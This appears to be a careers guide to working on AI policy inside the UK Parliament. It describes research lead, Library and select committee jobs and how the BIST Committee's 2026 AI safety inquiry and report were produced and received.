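The call for 2027–29 closed on 9 August 2026, and one of its seven posts was a lead on AI, digital and technology, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads*. UK Parliament planned to make appointments in November, finish vetting by February and have the leads start on 1 April 2027, according to its guidance notes for applicants. It does not appear to have announced the AI appointment by early December. Anyone who missed the call will probably have to wait for a 2029 cohort, if there is one, and it may not include AI because the subjects change each time. Climate, for example, had its own lead in 2023 but is not on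 the new list.

Applicants need a PhD or equivalent experience and must not yet be professors. UKRI pays 80 per cent of the cost, which should not normally exceed £240,000, and the applicant's university pays the rest, up to £48,000. The head of department or another senior manager must sign a form agreeing to this. Applicants also send a three-page CV without their name or institution, and the panel will not read a CV that identifies them.

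UK Parliament tells applicants that it is acceptable to have published research that takes a side, but prominent campaigning for a particular policy counts as a conflict of interest. An academic who had led a campaign to pause AI development would have to leave the campaign and might still not get the post.

### Permanent posts and members' enquiries

POST advertises few jobs close to AI. One was a contract post for an adviser on physical sciences and digital subjects, paying £43,614 to £50,374 (House of Commons, *Physical Sciences and Digital Adviser*, 2025).

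The Commons Library hires by policy subject. In August 2026 it advertised a permanent post, *Senior Researcher (Transport)*, at grade A2 with a salary of £60,180 to £70,204. The bottom of that range is about £14,000 more than the median salary for a senior parliamentary assistant in London. Posts without AI in the title may still suit people interested in it, because the transport researcher will probably deal with driverless cars, and the employment law researcher with AI at work. The House of Lords recruits and pays its own library staff, so the Commons figures are only a rough guide to their salaries.

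Selectors for the transport post wanted someone with excellent knowledge of at least one part of transport policy who could absorb technical material quickly, explain it to non-specialists with strict impartiality, and cover for colleagues on other subjects. People with less experience can apply to be a Library Researcher, which the House of Commons Library's *Current opportunities* describes as a development grade. Selectors for these posts look for research skills, an interest in policy or statistics and a willingness to learn. After six months' probation, researchers can apply to move up a grade by passing an assessment. Vacancies can appear at any time of year. Most applicants fill in a form with examples of their past work and may take a written test before a 45-minute interview.

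Library staff also publish briefings, generally without POST's long round of interviews, and they answer private enquiries from MPs and their staff. Suppose an MP is speaking on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on Thursday and asks on Tuesday which companies would have to report an attack that used AI. The researcher reads the bill, checks what ministers have said about it and sends a one-page answer. The researcher has no time to interview 20 people or send a draft to outside reviewers, so they need to know the subject already and recognise when an answer is uncertain.

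The enquiry is also confidential. If an opponent of the bill asks the same question, the researcher cannot reveal that anyone else has asked it. The researcher also cannot publicly take credit for the answer if either MP uses it in a speech.

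## Working for a select committee on an AI inquiry

Select committee staff, who are politically impartial like other House staff, can spend months on one question about AI and then produce a public report that the government is expected to respond to. A library researcher may spend an afternoon on a question and never find out what the MP did with the answer.

### Who does what

Some committees name their staff at the front of a report. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists ten. As clerk, Faten Hussein ran the team and advised members on procedure. The others were a second clerk, three committee specialists who did the policy work, two operations staff who handled arrangements for witnesses, hearings and visits, a media officer, a digital account manager, and Ethan Attwood, a fellow on placement from POST. Committees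 run several inquiries at once, so not all ten were working on AI.

Lords teams are smaller. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) lists a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer. A policy analyst does much the same job as a Commons specialist, but may be the only person on the team doing it.

Committees can also appoint specialist advisers, who are outside experts, usually senior academics, paid for occasional days of work. They suggest witnesses, explain technical evidence and comment on drafts. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, advised on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Specialist advisers are easy to confuse with committee specialists, who are employees and may be in their twenties.

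### Getting a specialist's job

The Commons recruits specialists for one committee at a time. In spring 2026 it advertised for a *Committee Specialist (Railways Policy)* and, for the health committee, a *Committee Specialist*. Neither job was about AI, but an AI specialist job would probably have the same pay and most of the same criteria. The salary range was £43,614 to £50,374, and the House makes most offers at the minimum, which is about £2,400 less than the median for a senior parliamentary assistant in London. The House also pays about 27 per cent of salary into a pension, and the health specialist could work from home up to three days a week.

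For both posts, selectors wanted detailed knowledge of the policy area and of what each organisation in it does. Research, practical work or experience of scrutiny could all count. An applicant who knows the technical literature on AI safety but not the difference between the AI Security Institute and a regulator would need to read up on the organisations. The other criteria were research, working with people, organisation and clear, impartial writing.

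Applicants for most committee jobs fill in a form with answers of up to 500 words, according to the House of Commons' *Select Committee Team Application Support Pack* (2025). Selectors score each answer and interview the highest-scoring applicants. Some roles also require a written test or a presentation, and the House tells candidates beforehand what it will assess. The two 2026 adverts don't specify a test, but it is still worth checking the full job description and practising a one-page briefing.

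The guide mainly criticises applicants for saying what they achieved but not how. It recommends that three quarters of an answer describe what the applicant personally did. "I briefed colleagues on AI regulation and my manager found it very clear" would score badly. A better answer would explain that the applicant cut a 12-page paper to two, replaced "open-weight model" with "a model anyone can download and alter", and asked a colleague from another team to mark anything that was still confusing.

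The health advert was open for two weeks, and the House warned that it might close early. The railways post was open only to UK nationals and required a counter-terrorism check. Jobs close to AI do come up, such as the permanent post on the science committee that the House of Commons advertised in November 2024 (*Committee Specialist*, 2024). The Lords hires separately, for example through the advert *Policy Analyst, Financial Services Regulation Committee*.

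### Starting with a letter

Specialists draft the committee's letters as well as its reports, and a letter is the quickest way to press a minister. Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was half about the summer's AI incident and half about Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Clifford had taken a senior role at the AI developer Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA, and Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

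Some of the questions in her House of Commons letter are harder to dodge than others. A minister can answer the one about the incident's implications with a paragraph about taking safety seriously. But she also asked which specific conflict-of-interest assessment the government had carried out before agreeing that Clifford could stay. That question is harder to answer vaguely because the government either did an assessment or didn't.

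Liam Byrne of the BIST Committee wrote to the same minister on 16 September and had an answer within a week, but learned very little from it. Narayan denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, enclosed an article he had published in *The Times* and said the government was keeping every option under consideration. Three weeks later Byrne's committee questioned officials in person, which makes it harder for witnesses to be vague because an MP can ask the question again. The committee's announcement quotes Byrne as saying the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

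### From an idea to a hearing

An inquiry normally begins with a scoping note, in which a specialist sets out the question, what other committees have already covered, who could give evidence and when a report would be most useful. Members then choose which inquiries to pursue. Ideas can come from outside the committee. The Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026) describes how the committee received more than 300 suggestions from the public, with AI among the main themes, and invited several researchers to pitch their work. One result was an inquiry into low-energy computing.

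The BIST Committee's AI inquiry opened with a hearing on 13 October 2026, but its staff had earlier work to draw on. Byrne had already mentioned plans for a hearing in a September letter, and the committee's predecessor, the Business and Trade Committee, had spent months on AI and jobs. That inquiry began with questions to two computer scientists, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall, and finished with three ministers in July, according to the transcript in the predecessor committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

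After the scoping note, a committee usually publishes a call for written evidence. Staff read the submissions, pick out the useful ones and look for people to question in public. The BIST Committee skipped the general call and promised narrower ones later. This saved weeks, but someone with good evidence and no contacts in Parliament had no obvious way to offer it at the start.

Staff suggest witnesses and members approve them. The first panel on 13 October was made up of former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind came next and had to respond to what the committee had just heard. The AI Security Institute and senior officials came last. The order was clever because it gave the companies no time to prepare a polished rebuttal.

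The choice of witnesses could also bias the inquiry. People who resign over safety know things that outsiders don't, but they aren't typical of AI companies' staff. According to the committee's description of the day, no panel included a business that buys AI or an independent researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A specialist who notices such a gap should propose someone to fill it, even if that person is less likely to make the news.

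Before each hearing, the specialist writes a brief with background on the witnesses and suggested questions, which the chair usually shares out among the members. Commons Library research helps with this. In *AI safety*, a Library briefing dated the day before the BIST hearing, Rough (2026) explains that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

Good briefs include follow-up questions. When Narayan appeared before the Human Rights Committee, he opened by saying that the UK would benefit from AI only if people trusted it, according to UK Parliament's transcript. A specialist can anticipate a statement like that and suggest that members ask whom someone can complain to, and under which law, if an employer's AI system wrongly flags them for dismissal. Members can ignore the suggestion, and the specialist, who sits behind them, cannot step in.

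### Agreeing the report

After the hearings, the specialist sorts the evidence by issue, discusses possible conclusions with the clerk and the chair, and writes a draft, which by convention is the chair's. Members go through it in private, propose amendments and can vote on them. The BIST Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so Labour could outvote the rest. But ministers find it easier to dismiss a report that split a committee along party lines, so chairs often soften a recommendation to keep every member's support. The specialist has to write the softer version even if they think it is wrong.

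The committee agreed *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November and published it on 18 November. Staff normally use a gap like this to check the text, prepare a press notice and send out advance copies. In the report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in how the UK deals with advanced AI:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
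2. Officials have no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on how developers train, contain and use models before release are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. There are too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as putting a model online for anyone to download.
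9. People whom AI harms have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee makes recommendations on each gap. It argues that the UK may need to combine targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention on AI safety. It wants ministers to publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

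### What speed gains and risks

The committee agreed its report only four weeks after the first hearing. Other AI inquiries have taken much longer. The Communications and Digital Committee's copyright inquiry, which opened in November 2025, took four months even though the committee deliberately kept the programme short.

| Committee and subject | Opened | Report published | Oral evidence | Written evidence |
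|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIST, AI safety | 13 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Three panels on the first day | No general call at launch |
| Lords Communications and Digital, AI and copyright | 3 November 2025 | 6 March 2026 | 7 hearings, 21 witnesses | 29 submissions |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, AI regulation | July 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 10 hearings | Over 70 submissions |
| Commons science committee, AI governance | 20 October 2022 | 28 May 2024 | 33 witnesses | Over 100 submissions |

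Slow inquiries can go out of date. As the Human Rights Committee was finishing its inquiry, a new Prime Minister took office and the department it had been studying disappeared. The committee had to argue that its evidence was still relevant, partly because Narayan was still the minister responsible for AI, and it acknowledged many major developments since it had stopped taking evidence. The science committee agreed its 2024 report the day after the Prime Minister called a general election, so it had to address its recommendations to whoever won.

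The BIST Committee avoided this problem by publishing while the summer's incidents were still fresh and before the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, where ministers want to discuss AI. But a four-week inquiry leaves less time to test whether ten proposals work together, or what they would cost a small British developer. Opponents can also say that the committee heard from too few people. Members have partly dealt with this by keeping the inquiry open, calling the report the first in a series and asking for evidence on the international convention. If later witnesses find faults in the first report, the committee should correct them publicly.

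Taking longer doesn't ensure agreement either. The Lords committee's report covered the arguments for and against changing copyright law, but the industry body techUK (2026) still rejected its recommendations.

### What reports change

The government is supposed to reply to a select committee report within two months, but ministers face no penalty for missing the deadline. The Human Rights Committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including duties on both the companies that develop AI and those that use it. The reply was due on 14 November. It had not appeared when ten campaigners and academics wrote to the Prime Minister in the *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the Open Rights Group posted on 1 December, and it was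 still missing a few days later. If a reply is late, staff can draft a reminder for the chair to send, or suggest asking the minister about it at the next hearing. The reply to the BIST Committee is due by 18 January 2027.

*Selective Influence* (2011), the best-known research on what committees achieve, is more encouraging. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40 per cent of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share. Calls for small changes succeeded more often than calls for large ones, though about a third of the calls for significant changes succeeded. Russell and Benton also found influence that these counts miss, such as officials preparing a policy more carefully because a committee might ask about it. The figures are old, and governments may have accepted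 some recommendations they were going to carry out anyway.

Copyright is an example of that problem. In a consultation that began in December 2024, the government's preferred option was to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. On 6 March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged ministers to rule out this approach. Twelve days later, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option in a statement, as Caroline Dinenage of the House of Commons culture committee recalled in a letter in October.

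The committee's staff can't accurately claim on their CVs that the inquiry made the government drop its preferred option. The Lords report itself cites a hearing in September 2025, two months before the inquiry opened, as evidence that the government no longer had one. By then more than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries had written to the Prime Minister, and peers had fought for months over amendments on the subject. The March report may have made it harder for ministers to go back to the opt-out, but the committee didn't get everything it wanted. Dinenage was still asking in October about transparency and what the government would do next.

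The BIST report raises the same difficulty. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles for AI: human control, transparency (including rapid reporting of incidents), independent checks on developers and using AI for good. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that the report had set out many of them a fortnight earlier. The two do overlap on incidents and independent checks, but Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, which had just sent him a letter of warning, and conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The report did give Byrne something to hold Burnham to when questioning him that day. The principles don't yet have legal force.

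The evidence of influence is stronger for a much narrower request. In 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the government check whether regulators had the powers they needed to deal with AI. The committee noted in its 2024 report that the government had agreed to do so. Staff could compare that commitment directly with the recommendation. The work was still unfinished when the election came, and the committee could only urge the next government to complete it.
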